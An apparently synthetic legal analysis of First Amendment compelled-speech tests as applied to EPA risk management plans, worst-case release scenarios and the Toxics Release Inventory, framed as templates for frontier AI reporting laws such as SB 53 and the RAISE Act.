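# Hazard and worst-case disclosure mandates in regulated industries as templates for frontier AI reporting

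## Hazard reporting duties and the law of compelled speech

A hazard reporting duty is a legal obligation on a firm to record or report the dangers its business creates. American law contains many such duties, including four that have been in force for decades. Facilities that hold large amounts of listed hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including a model of a worst-case release. Factories report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA, which publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Drug makers send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adverse-event reports, which describe harm in people who took a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Employers keep logs of work-related injuries and illnesses under the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Frontier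 AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now have reporting duties too, under state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses these laws.

All of these laws make companies disclose information they might prefer to keep private. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including the freedom to stay silent, for companies as well as individuals. Yet there are almost no First Amendment cases about reporting chemical accidents or keeping injury logs. Companies tend to challenge newer reporting laws quickly. California enacted a law on social media reports in September 2022, and X Corp., the owner of the platform X, sued a year later. That suit led to *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court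 for California and other western states. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over California's law on AI training data just as that law took effect.

### Compelled speech and the three tests

*First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025) defines compelled speech roughly as speech that the government requires a person or company to make. Judges usually treat a law that compels speech as content-based, because prescribing a message changes what the speaker would otherwise have said. The default test for such laws is strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the legislature must use a less restrictive measure if one would serve that interest.

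Commercial speech gets less protection. Its core is speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, and one of the utilities, Central Hudson, sued. The Court agreed that the state had a substantial interest in conserving energy but ruled for the company.

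The Court's test for commercial speech, now known as intermediate scrutiny, has four parts. To be protected, the speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. If it is, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating it, the law must directly advance that interest, and the law must be no more extensive than necessary. The Court gave two reasons for allowing more regulation of commercial speech than of other speech. Businesses know their products and markets well enough to judge whether their statements are accurate, and the profit motive makes commercial speech hard to deter.

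Five years after *Central Hudson*, which concerned a ban on speech, the Supreme Court (1985) considered a required disclosure in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised for clients among women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that "if there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients", but it didn't say that clients who lost would still owe costs. Lawyers distinguish costs from fees, but most readers do not. Ohio's highest court reprimanded him, partly for that omission and partly for using a drawing of the device and offering legal advice. The Supreme Court threw out the reprimand over the drawing and the advice but upheld the part about costs. The majority reasoned that people value commercial speech for the information it gives consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal"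 interest in withholding a fact about his own services.

Zauderer review follows from that reasoning and is the most lenient of the three tests. A required commercial disclosure passes if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, is reasonably related to the state's interest, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. In Zauderer, that interest was preventing deception. The government need not show that it chose the least restrictive means.

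The choice of test can decide whether a disclosure requirement is lawful, as shown by a second disclosure that Ohio seemed to want in Zauderer's newspaper advertisement, the percentage he charged. The majority applied the lenient test and found it enough that the requirement did not seem "intrinsically burdensome". Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, wanted something close to intermediate scrutiny. On that approach, Ohio had to show a need for the disclosure before the burden on the lawyer mattered, which left the requirement in doubt, and Brennan dissented from this part of the reprimand. Under strict scrutiny, the requirement would probably have been unlawful. Zauderer had argued that the state could protect clients by regulating the fee agreements themselves and leaving the advertisements alone. All the justices who addressed that argument thought it misplaced for a commercial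 disclosure, but it is the kind of argument that defeats a law under strict scrutiny.

### How far the lenient test reaches

For many years courts generally reviewed required factual disclosures by businesses under Zauderer. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) made that less certain. California had imposed two notices on clinics for pregnant women, aimed at "crisis pregnancy centers", which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a telephone number. Unlicensed ones had to state that they were not licensed medical facilities, both on a sign in 48-point type at the entrance and in all their advertising.

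The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that both notices probably violated the First Amendment. Zauderer review did not apply to the licensed clinics' notice, because it described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice also failed intermediate scrutiny, because California had left out most of its nearly 1,000 community clinics without explanation and could have run its own information campaign. The notice for unlicensed centres failed even if Zauderer's lenient test applied, because a disclosure must remedy a harm that is more than hypothetical and the state had no evidence that women mistook the centres for licensed clinics.

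*NIFLA* left judges to decide what "uncontroversial" means outside the context of abortion, and they have not limited controversy to political disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace how the Ninth Circuit has applied the term. In 2019 that court upheld a city's requirement that shops warn buyers about carrying phones in their pockets, despite disagreement over the danger of radio-frequency radiation. Later decisions went against cancer warnings for acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. This complicates hazard reporting, because experts often dispute the size of a hazard.

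Courts also disagree about which disclosures the lenient test covers. In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, used it to uphold labels naming the country where a meat animal was born, raised and slaughtered, although nobody claimed that the labels cured a deception. A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a panel of the same court held, two to one, that the test covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, which would exclude a report to an agency.

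A hazard report may not even count as commercial speech, since a document like a chemical plant's accident plan does not offer anything for sale. Some courts read the category more broadly, to include information for the parties to a transaction. In March 2026 the judge in xAI's case relied on Ninth Circuit decisions about "actual or potential" transactions to find that California's training-data disclosures probably qualified, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported. On that reading, a report that helps customers compare products is commercial speech, but one that helps a fire brigade prepare for an explosion fits less easily. If it falls outside the category, the default is strict scrutiny, which would oddly subject the most useful safety reports to the harshest test.

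A court can avoid all three tests by treating a law as regulating conduct and affecting speech only incidentally. The government then needs little more than a rational reason for the law. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw and that the Supreme Court has not often upheld a law on this basis. The *NIFLA* majority did accept this reasoning for informed consent rules, which require a doctor to explain the risks of an operation before performing it. The licensed clinics' notice did not qualify because it applied whether or not a patient sought any procedure.

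### Three mandates that courts rejected

The disclosure in the D.C. Circuit case concerned gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten, whose sale can fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Under a 2010 statute and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, companies had to investigate their supplies and, where applicable, state in a report and on their websites that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The majority objected to this phrase because it saw it as a metaphor for moral guilt that forced a company to "confess blood on its hands" even if the company rejected that view of its responsibility. It also found no proof that the disclosures would reduce the violence.

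*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. Each company had to state whether and how its terms of service defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and give detailed figures on the posts it had flagged in each category. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that this required a company to recast its practices in the state's vocabulary and reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

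In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same court considered a California law that required online businesses to report the risks their services posed to children and the steps they took to reduce them. The court blocked the requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content (quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold). To do that, a company must decide which content is harmful. The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, had told the court that parts of the law intruded on editorial choices.

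The outcome in *X Corp.* depended almost entirely on which test the court applied. The district judge applied *Zauderer* review and found the reports factual and uncontroversial, because a company only had to identify its existing policies and a report is not controversial merely because its subject is. The appeals panel classed the same reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, which California did not argue the law could survive. The state's main defence had been that it wanted only transparency. The panel replied, "Transparency into what?", and gave the example of a law requiring a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some customers might want that information, but their interest would not make it commercial speech. The panel also thought it immaterial, or at least not decisive, that a company had to convey its position only where it already had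 a policy. It did not decide whether California could demand the plain text of a company's terms of service and a description of how the company enforces them.

### Upheld laws and unchallenged laws

Decades of unchallenged compliance with a duty are evidence that it is constitutional, but not proof. When a court upholds a law, it gives reasons, and its holding binds lower courts in similar cases. For example, any state that wants lawyers to disclose costs in their advertising can rely on *Zauderer*. If nobody has sued over a duty, a company that challenges it now faces no earlier ruling on that duty. Other firms may have chosen not to sue for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as the cost of a lawsuit.

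The judges in the conflict-minerals case disagreed about whether the wide acceptance of disclosure rules bears on their constitutionality. In dissent, Judge Srinivasan wrote that companies selling securities must disclose all sorts of information about their products, and that "no one thinks" the ordinary requirements raise a serious First Amendment problem. Judge Randolph, for the majority, answered by citing Dickens on the lazy maxim that whatever is, is right. He added that the SEC had described this rule as quite different from its usual ones, which protect investors. Randolph was right that a practice does not become lawful by being common. But Srinivasan fairly described how lawyers had behaved, and it would be surprising if judges gave that no weight.

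The *NIFLA* majority wrote that it did not "question the legality of health and safety warnings long considered permissible". This offers some reassurance about the older hazard disclosure duties, but the majority referred to warnings, not reports to agencies, and its statement is not a holding because no such warning was before the Court. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that almost every disclosure law requires someone to convey a particular message, and that without an explanation of which laws are safe, the disclaimer was more likely to invite lawsuits than to prevent them.

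Rulings against disclosure laws also differ in how much they settle. The conflict-minerals ruling was a final judgment, but it covered only the required description. *NIFLA* and *X Corp.* were appeals over preliminary injunctions, which suspend a law while a case proceeds, so the judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win. The *NIFLA* majority expressly left California free to gather better evidence for its notice for unlicensed centres.

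A law's age may still help it survive a challenge. The Supreme Court has allowed some content-based restrictions on speech where the government offers "persuasive evidence" of a long tradition behind them, even if courts had not previously recognised that tradition. Courts have not settled whether that reasoning extends to reporting duties. If it does, decades of unchallenged filings would count in favour of the older duties, while a state defending a new reporting law would first have to persuade a court that its law belongs to the same tradition.

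## EPA risk management plans and worst-case release scenarios

A risk management plan must describe a hypothetical accident that will probably never happen, which none of the other three older duties requires. If any traditional hazard report raises a First Amendment problem, the risk management plan is the most likely one to do so.

### From Bhopal to the 1996 rule

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical. More than 3,700 people died, most in a residential area near the plant, according to EPA's 2024 rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. American accidents have been much smaller. One of the worst, a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers, injured at least 150 people and caused $1.8 billion in property damage.

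Congress had such disasters in mind when it added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act in 1990. The section required EPA to write "reasonable regulations" for preventing accidental releases and responding to them. At a minimum, the regulations had to require any facility holding more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance to prepare a plan with a hazard assessment, an accident history, a prevention programme and a response programme. The statute itself required the hazard assessment to evaluate worst-case releases, but EPA supplied the method.

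Congress wanted the first regulations by November 1993. EPA published its list of substances in January 1994 and the main rule in June 1996, and the first plans were due on 21 June 1999. OSHA had already issued a standard for chemical processes in 1992. The two rules overlap heavily on prevention, but OSHA's protects workers, and EPA's also requires an assessment of how an accident would affect people outside the facility.

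### Who files and what a plan contains

About 11,740 facilities have current plans on file. They include oil refineries, large chemical plants, waterworks, farm-supply depots and food warehouses that use ammonia for refrigeration. A facility must file a plan if a single process holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of propane. Facilities must revise and resubmit their plans every five years, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*.

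The regulation sorts processes into three programmes, based partly on the worst-case calculation. Under the current *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a process must meet three conditions to qualify for Program 1, which has the lightest requirements. It must have had no accident in the past five years that killed or injured anyone offsite or required an environmental clean-up there. Its worst-case release must not reach any place where members of the public live, work or gather. The facility must also have coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. Program 3, which has the strictest requirements, covers processes that don't qualify for Program 1 and are either in certain industries or already subject to OSHA's standard. Program 2 covers the rest.

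A Program 1 plan contains little more than the worst-case scenario, the accident history and a certification. Facilities in the other two programs must also have a management system, run emergency exercises, and describe how they prevent accidents and would respond to one. Most of the rule's requirements therefore govern conduct, which the plan summarizes. A government lawyer defending the plan could argue that any burden on speech is incidental to safety regulation.

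The Program 1 certification is the only place where EPA dictates the company's wording. The signatory must declare, among other things, that "No additional measures are necessary to prevent offsite impacts from accidental releases." On its own, that sentence reads more like a judgement than a fact, and courts objected to government-scripted statements in *NIFLA* and the conflict-minerals case. A company seems unlikely to sue over this one, though, because it signs only when its calculation and accident record already support the statement, and signing brings it lighter regulation.

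### The worst-case scenario, step by step

The company starts the calculation with the largest amount of a substance that a single vessel or pipe could release, choosing the failure that would cause harm at the greatest distance. It doesn't add vessels together, and EPA has confirmed that this holds even when two vessels share a pipe with a closed valve. The company may take into account what the rule calls administrative controls, which are written procedures such as a limit on how much operators may put in a tank.

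For a toxic gas, the company must also assume that the whole quantity escapes in ten minutes. It would assume, for instance, that a vessel holding 6 tonnes of hydrogen sulfide empties at 600 kg a minute, whatever the pressure, temperature or size of the hole. Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* points out that the "credible" worst case in most studies is instead a clean break of the vessel's largest pipe connection, with a flow rate that depends on all three factors.

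EPA also requires the company to assume a wind speed of 1.5 metres per second and "F" atmospheric stability, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. These conditions are typical of a calm, clear night, when a gas cloud stays concentrated over a long distance. The company can use milder assumptions only if local records show that conditions were never that bad in the previous three years.

Companies may count only passive safeguards and administrative controls when they estimate a worst-case release, according to SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a summary by South Carolina's environmental regulator. Passive safeguards work without people, machinery or power, so an earth wall around a tank counts but a gas detector that closes a valve does not, however reliable it is. EPA's *References for Consequence Analysis Methods* (1999), the technical appendices to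 the agency's guidance, also allows a company to assume that a gas leaves a building at 55 percent of the rate at which it leaks inside, provided that the release would not destroy the building. Under that assumption, the hydrogen sulfide would reach the open air at 330 kg a minute if it leaked indoors.

The company then calculates how far the harm would extend. For a toxic substance, this is the distance at which the concentration in the air drops to a level that EPA sets for that substance. The level is 200 parts per million for ammonia, 3 for chlorine, and 0.5 for methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal. For an explosion, it is the distance at which the pressure wave drops to 1 pound per square inch (psi) above normal, which is enough to shatter windows and damage houses.

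Finally, the company draws a circle around the point of release, with that distance as the radius. It estimates the number of residents inside to two significant digits, and can use census data to do so. It also notes whether the circle contains schools, hospitals, parks and similar places. The population figure isn't a forecast of casualties, because a real gas cloud would drift in one direction and miss most of the circle.

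### A worked example

Suppose that a chemical plant keeps 50,000 kg of propane in one tank. EPA's guidance gives this formula for the distance to 1 psi:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H / H_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres and W is the weight of propane in kilograms. H is the heat a kilogram of propane gives off when it burns (46,333 kilojoules), and H_TNT is the equivalent for TNT (4,680 kilojoules). The 0.1 means a tenth of the fuel contributes to the blast. The 17 converts an amount of TNT into the distance at which its blast wave has weakened to 1 psi.

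Propane releases 9.9 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so a tenth of the tank, or 5,000 kg of propane, is equivalent to about 49,500 kg of TNT. The cube root of 49,500 is 36.7, and multiplying by 17 gives 624 metres. The process can qualify for Program 1 only if the nearest house is farther away than that.

Because the distance depends on the cube root of the quantity, doubling the propane to 100,000 kg extends it only to about 786 metres. The single-vessel rule can also reduce the reported distance. If the plant kept its 50,000 kg in two equal tanks, it would report the distance for 25,000 kg, about 495 metres, and the circle would cover 37 percent less ground. That makes sense if only one tank fails, but fires can spread between tanks. According to Primatech, a safety consultancy, EPA asked for comments on whether counting everything stored in one place would better represent the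 worst case. EPA has kept the single-vessel definition.

The choice of a tenth also affects the result. At 3 percent, the distance for the original tank would be about 418 metres instead of 624. EPA made that choice, which involves scientific judgement and a policy preference for caution, while the company supplies the weight of propane and does the calculation.

Only part of the method is compulsory. The regulation fixes the quantity, the endpoints and the weather, and it requires the 10 percent figure in any model that uses TNT equivalence. The full formula appears only in guidance, and EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) states that it does not replace the regulations. Companies may use other models, including proprietary ones, subject to conditions. EPA acknowledges that its simple methods may overestimate distances and that more complex models,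 which can be expensive, may give smaller ones. Two plants with identical chlorine tanks could therefore report different distances and both comply with the rule.

The result is arguably "purely factual", as Zauderer review requires. The company states that, on EPA's assumptions, a blast from this tank would reach 624 metres, and anyone can check the calculation. It can say this honestly even if it finds the assumptions absurd, because it does not have to say that an explosion is likely or even possible. The best counterargument is that a correct calculation can mislead. A family 500 metres away may read the plan as a warning of real danger, when the tank has safeguards that the method ignores. Courts have sometimes been unwilling to call a disclosure factual if it is literally true but gives a false impression. To counter exaggeration, EPA requires most facilities to describe a second, more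 realistic accident.

### The alternative scenario

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Offsite consequence analysis* requires facilities in Programs 2 and 3 to submit at least one alternative release scenario as well as the worst case. The alternative should be an accident, such as a split hose or a leaking valve, that is more likely than the worst case but would normally still cause harm beyond the fence. The endpoints are the same, but the facility can choose the accident, assume typical local weather and count active safeguards such as alarms, sprinklers and automatic shut-off valves. EPA says it has specified few of the assumptions.

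The more realistic alternative scenario is therefore harder to defend as pure fact than the worst case. To choose it, a company has to predict which accidents are more likely and how well its equipment would perform, and no formula settles those judgements. Taken literally, the Ninth Circuit's objection in *NetChoice v. Bonta* to making businesses "opine" on risks would apply to the alternative scenario but not to the worst case. A company may prefer to be free to describe its own plant in its own way, but for First Amendment purposes that freedom means the government is asking for its opinion.

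The two laws still differ in subject matter. NetChoice's members had to decide which content harms children, and people disagree about that for moral and political reasons. People may also disagree about how fast a hose would leak, but few of them have a political stake in the answer.

### The fight over publication

The original law made risk management plans public. As the first filing date approached in 1999, security officials worried that terrorists could use a national, searchable collection of worst-case scenarios to choose targets. In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted access to the "offsite consequence analysis", the part of the plan that contains the scenarios. (The act also exempted propane and other flammable fuels that a facility burns itself or sells at retail, so the tank in the example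 would have to hold propane for some other use, such as making plastics.)

A Justice Department assessment in 2000 found that compiling data already open to the public would help criminals identify targets. EPA's assessment of the benefits, also in 2000, found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to cut back the 2024 rule, describes both assessments.

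As a compromise, the government let people read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms. According to EPA, each reader may view the scenarios for ten facilities a year anywhere in the country, plus any facility whose worst-case circle reaches into the reader's local emergency planning district. Even large states have few reading rooms, and they are seldom near the plants. Companies remain free to publish their own scenarios. For more than 25 years, the federal government has required companies to write these scenarios while making it difficult for the public to read them.

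Since 2017, debate has mostly concerned the rest of the plan, and the rules have changed with each administration. According to EPA, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety after an explosion in West, Texas, in April 2013. The resulting amendments, issued in January 2017, would have required facilities to give hazard information to any member of the public within 45 days of a request. Most of the amendments never took effect, according to EPA. In 2019 the agency repealed the request system, reasoning that it had given too little weight to security in 2017. It kept a requirement that facilities hold a public meeting within 90 days of an accident that causes harm offsite.

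The 2024 rule again let people request information from a facility, but only if they live, work or spend significant time within six miles of it. EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of worst-case distances for toxic substances fall within that range. The rule also required facilities to translate the information on request. Around the same time, EPA opened an online database, the RMP Public Data Tool, with most of the information that the 1999 act does not restrict.

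On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to end the request system again and rely on the database. The database would list each facility's chemicals, accident history and emergency arrangements, but it would no longer have a map, and users could search only by county or facility name. EPA said it knew of no new data linking publication of this information to crime. It cited research on 84 deliberate attacks on chemical and petrochemical sites, which found no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a period when the most sensitive information was hard to get.

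The proposal is deregulatory, but it would also make publication easier to defend constitutionally. The 2024 rule requires a company to answer its neighbours directly, whereas under the proposal the company would report to EPA, which would then inform the public. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court faulted California for making clinics deliver a message that the state could have delivered itself. EPA does not mention this advantage. It justifies the change by citing uniform access and the cost to companies of the 2024 rule's information requirements, about $12.8 million a year.

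EPA does not appear to have finalised the proposal by early December 2026. It took comments until 11 May, and its page on the programme, last updated on 3 August, still described the changes as a proposal. In an August note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. Until EPA issues one, the 2024 rule remains in force, and facilities must comply with most of its new requirements by 10 May 2027.

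### Whether the plans prevent accidents

EPA estimated, from companies' own reports, that accidents at facilities with risk management plans cost $540 million a year from 2016 to 2020. The estimate covers deaths, injuries, property damage and evacuations. It leaves out lost production, which often costs two or three times as much as the property damage, and the period included no accident on the scale of Pasadena or Bhopal. Guignet and colleagues (2023), in a study EPA cites, found that an accident with effects beyond the facility's boundary lowered nearby house prices by 2 to 3 percent for 10 to 12 years. The loss averaged $5,350 per home and totaled $39.5 billion around 661 facilities.

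It is much less clear that filing plans has reduced this damage. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that killed or injured people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's main trade association, welcomed the proposed rule changes and spoke of "decades of success" in reducing incidents. The two claims may cover different periods and different companies. Neither isolates the effect of the plans, which would be difficult for two reasons. Thousands of facilities became subject to the duty on the same day in 1999, so there was no obvious comparison group. The duty was also introduced together with prevention programmes that might have reduced accidents without any report to EPA.

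In its 2026 proposal, EPA aims to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current standards reduce accidents. In the same proposal, it justifies keeping the public database by citing its finding from 2000 that disclosure probably reduces accidents. The two positions are compatible if disclosure reduces accidents and some of the other requirements don't, but the finding from 2000 was a prediction, and EPA cites no later measurement that confirms it.

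The agency's main target is a set of requirements for refineries and chemical plants to study safer technologies and, in some cases, adopt them. EPA estimates the cost at $208.9 million a year for the facilities that would have to adopt them. Accidents at those facilities cost an average of $277.6 million a year from 2014 to 2023, so the requirements would have to prevent three-quarters of the damage to pay for themselves. They seem unlikely to prevent that much damage from ordinary accidents. But those ten years included no catastrophe, and Congress passed section 112(r) because of catastrophes. Preventing one accident like the one in Pasadena would cover the cost for more than eight years on property damage alone.

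The weak evidence could matter in court. The D.C. Circuit counted a similar lack of proof against the SEC in the conflict-minerals case, and a chemical company could quote EPA's statements about missing data. The government would have a better answer here, because the plans can be useful even if they don't prevent accidents. Firefighters need to know what is in a tank before they approach it, and EPA cites research reviews that found people are better prepared to respond to an emergency if they receive information beforehand. But these benefits depend on someone using the plans. In a 2023 survey, states reported 2,554 active local emergency planning committees and 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, about a third of the total.

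### The lawsuits

Companies, states and community groups have fought over EPA's risk management rules for years. When EPA issued the 2017 amendments, opponents filed three petitions asking it to reconsider. EPA then postponed the amendments for 20 months, and community groups and several states sued to make them take effect sooner. In *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit struck down the delay because it violated the Clean Air Act and was arbitrary. The court added that EPA could still change the requirements through a properly reasoned rule, and EPA issued a rule changing them in 2019.

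Opponents of the 2024 rule also petitioned the D.C. Circuit. After the change of administration, EPA told the court that it would reassess the rule, and the dispute moved back to the agency, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In such cases, courts usually consider whether EPA stayed within its statutory powers and gave adequate reasons. The Clean Air Act also lets a court set aside a rule that violates a constitutional right, so the challengers could have added a First Amendment claim without filing a separate suit.

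No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a risk management plan. Industry's comments on the rules suggest that compelled speech was not a major concern. EPA lists the objections that industry groups raised to the 2024 rule's public-information requirements: the requirements lacked supporting evidence, cost too much, duplicated another law, used an arbitrary six-mile radius and could help terrorists or hackers. The list does not include compelled speech, although the groups were well-funded trade associations with experienced lawyers and were objecting to a duty to communicate with the public.

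The 2024 rule nevertheless contains one requirement that looks more vulnerable to legal challenge than anything in the 1996 version. A safety review may recommend bringing an old plant up to current engineering standards. If the company declines, it must record its reasons and, on request, give its neighbours both the recommendation and its justification for rejecting it. The company then has to defend a contested decision to an audience that may be hostile, which is closer to the reports in *X Corp.* than to calculating the effects of a propane explosion with a formula. This duty takes effect in May 2027, but the 2026 proposal would repeal it, so it may be repealed before anyone has reason to challenge it.

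## The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory covers chemicals that a facility actually released or sent away as waste over a year of ordinary business, unlike a risk management plan, which describes scenarios. This should make the inventory easier to defend as fact, although many of its figures are estimates and the law doesn't require facilities to install monitors to check them.

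### Who must report

Congress created the inventory in section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, passed in October 1986, less than two years after Bhopal. Under that section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Toxic chemical release forms*, a facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees, and manufactured, processed or otherwise used more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical in the previous calendar year. It files a form for each such chemical with both EPA and its state by 1 July.

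The original law covered only manufacturers. EPA can add other industries if they are relevant to the law's purposes, and it has added metal mines, coal- and oil-burning power stations and, from 2022, natural gas processing plants. It can also order a particular facility to report, for example because of its history of releases or its closeness to a town.

The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical a facility manufactures or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way, for example as a cleaning solvent. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) gives much lower thresholds of 10 or 100 pounds for "chemicals of special concern", including those that persist and build up in living things, and 0.1 gram for dioxins. The threshold is 100 pounds for PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in non-stick coatings and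 firefighting foam.

These thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a facility handles, not how much it releases. A plant that processes a million pounds in a sealed system must file even if it releases almost nothing, while a workshop that uses 9,000 pounds of an ordinary solvent doesn't have to file even if all of it evaporates.

The Toxics Release Inventory covers more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories. EPA may add a chemical if there is enough evidence that it can cause serious short-term illness beyond a facility's boundary, cancer or other lasting harm to people, or significant damage to the environment. Facilities reported on only 522 of the 827 chemicals listed for 2022, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*.

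### What the form asks

For each chemical, the facility reports what it uses the chemical for, the largest amount on site at any time (as a range), how it treats its waste and how well the treatment works. It also reports how much of the chemical entered the air, water and land during the year. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 requires facilities to report recycling and any steps they took to produce less waste as well.

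A senior manager must certify that the amounts "are accurate based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer", in the wording reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions*. As with the Program 1 certification in a risk management plan, the government wrote the statement and the company must sign it. But this one covers only the accuracy of the reported amounts, so the manager doesn't have to declare that the plant is safe or needs no further precautions.

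A company can withhold only a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret. It must instead name a general class, such as "solvent", and still report the quantities. The U.S. Code requires the company to send EPA the full report with an explanation, and to show that it has kept the identity confidential, that no other law makes the identity public, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that a rival couldn't easily discover the chemical by reverse engineering. Anyone can petition EPA to reject the claim. A doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient in an emergency can get the name immediately, without first signing a confidentiality agreement.

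### From purchase records to a published figure

Suppose a factory with 60 employees cleans metal parts with toluene, a listed solvent. It had 2,000 pounds in its storeroom on 1 January, bought 40,000 pounds during the year and had 3,000 pounds left on 31 December. It used 39,000 pounds, which is over the 10,000-pound threshold, so it must file a form.

The environmental manager now has to work out where the 39,000 pounds went. A waste contractor's records show that the factory sent 12,000 pounds of dirty solvent to a recycler, and a laboratory test found that it was 75 percent toluene, which accounts for 9,000 pounds. The factory's water permit already requires it to test its discharge, and those tests imply that 100 pounds reached the river. The other 29,900 pounds must have evaporated.

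Some of that vapour never reached the outside air, because hoods above the cleaning tanks draw it into a burner. The manager estimates from the design of the hoods that they caught 20,000 pounds. The burner's manufacturer says it destroys 95 percent of what enters it. The account for the year is then:

| Where the toluene went | Pounds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recycler | 9,000 | Contractor's records and laboratory test |
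| River | 100 | Tests required by the water permit |
| Destroyed in the burner | 19,000 | Estimated capture and manufacturer's figure |
| Air, through the burner's chimney | 1,000 | Estimated capture and manufacturer's figure |
| Air, through doors and vents | 9,900 | The remainder |
| Total | 39,000 | Purchase and stock records |

Engineers call this method a mass balance. Facilities may also use emission factors, which are typical rates of release for a given activity, or what EPA calls "best engineering judgement". If a facility already has representative measurements, EPA expects it to use them.

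The manager enters the figures in EPA's reporting software, which catches common mistakes, and a senior official certifies them. EPA then publishes the data online. Facilities had to report their 2024 releases by 1 July 2025, and EPA (2025) published preliminary figures for more than 21,000 facilities on 5 August. Anyone who looked up this factory would see that it released 11,000 pounds of toluene, 10,900 of them into the air.

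Nobody measured those 10,900 pounds. If the hoods had caught 15,000 pounds of vapour instead of 20,000, the total release would have been 15,750 pounds, or 43 percent more. The manager could have reported either figure in good faith.

### Estimates as facts

Section 313 allows "reasonable estimates" where data are not readily available, and it does not require a facility to monitor or measure its releases beyond what other laws demand. This keeps the cost of reporting down, which helps under Zauderer review because a disclosure must not be unduly burdensome. It also raises the question of whether an unmeasured figure is "purely factual".

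A factory that reports toluene to the Toxics Release Inventory released a definite amount last year, whether or not anyone measured it, so an engineer's calculation of that amount can be factually wrong. The alternative scenario in a risk management plan has no such correct figure, because it describes an accident that has not happened.

A company might object that its estimate depends on a judgement about the hoods, so the government is forcing it to publish a guess. This objection has some force when the plausible range is as wide as in the example. But the company certifies only that its figure is a reasonable estimate from the data it has, and either figure meets that standard. It can also choose to measure the releases instead. The same issue arises with the greenhouse-gas figures that California now requires large companies to report.

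Companies do not have to state on the form whether their releases endanger anyone. EPA warns that a small amount of one chemical may be more harmful than a large amount of another, and that the data alone do not show whether people nearby were exposed. Scientists and companies are most likely to disagree about such questions, which EPA partly answers itself when it decides which chemicals to list. A manufacturer that considers its chemical harmless can therefore report releasing 11,000 pounds without endorsing EPA's view. The cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate, by contrast, would have made companies pass on a disputed conclusion to their customers.

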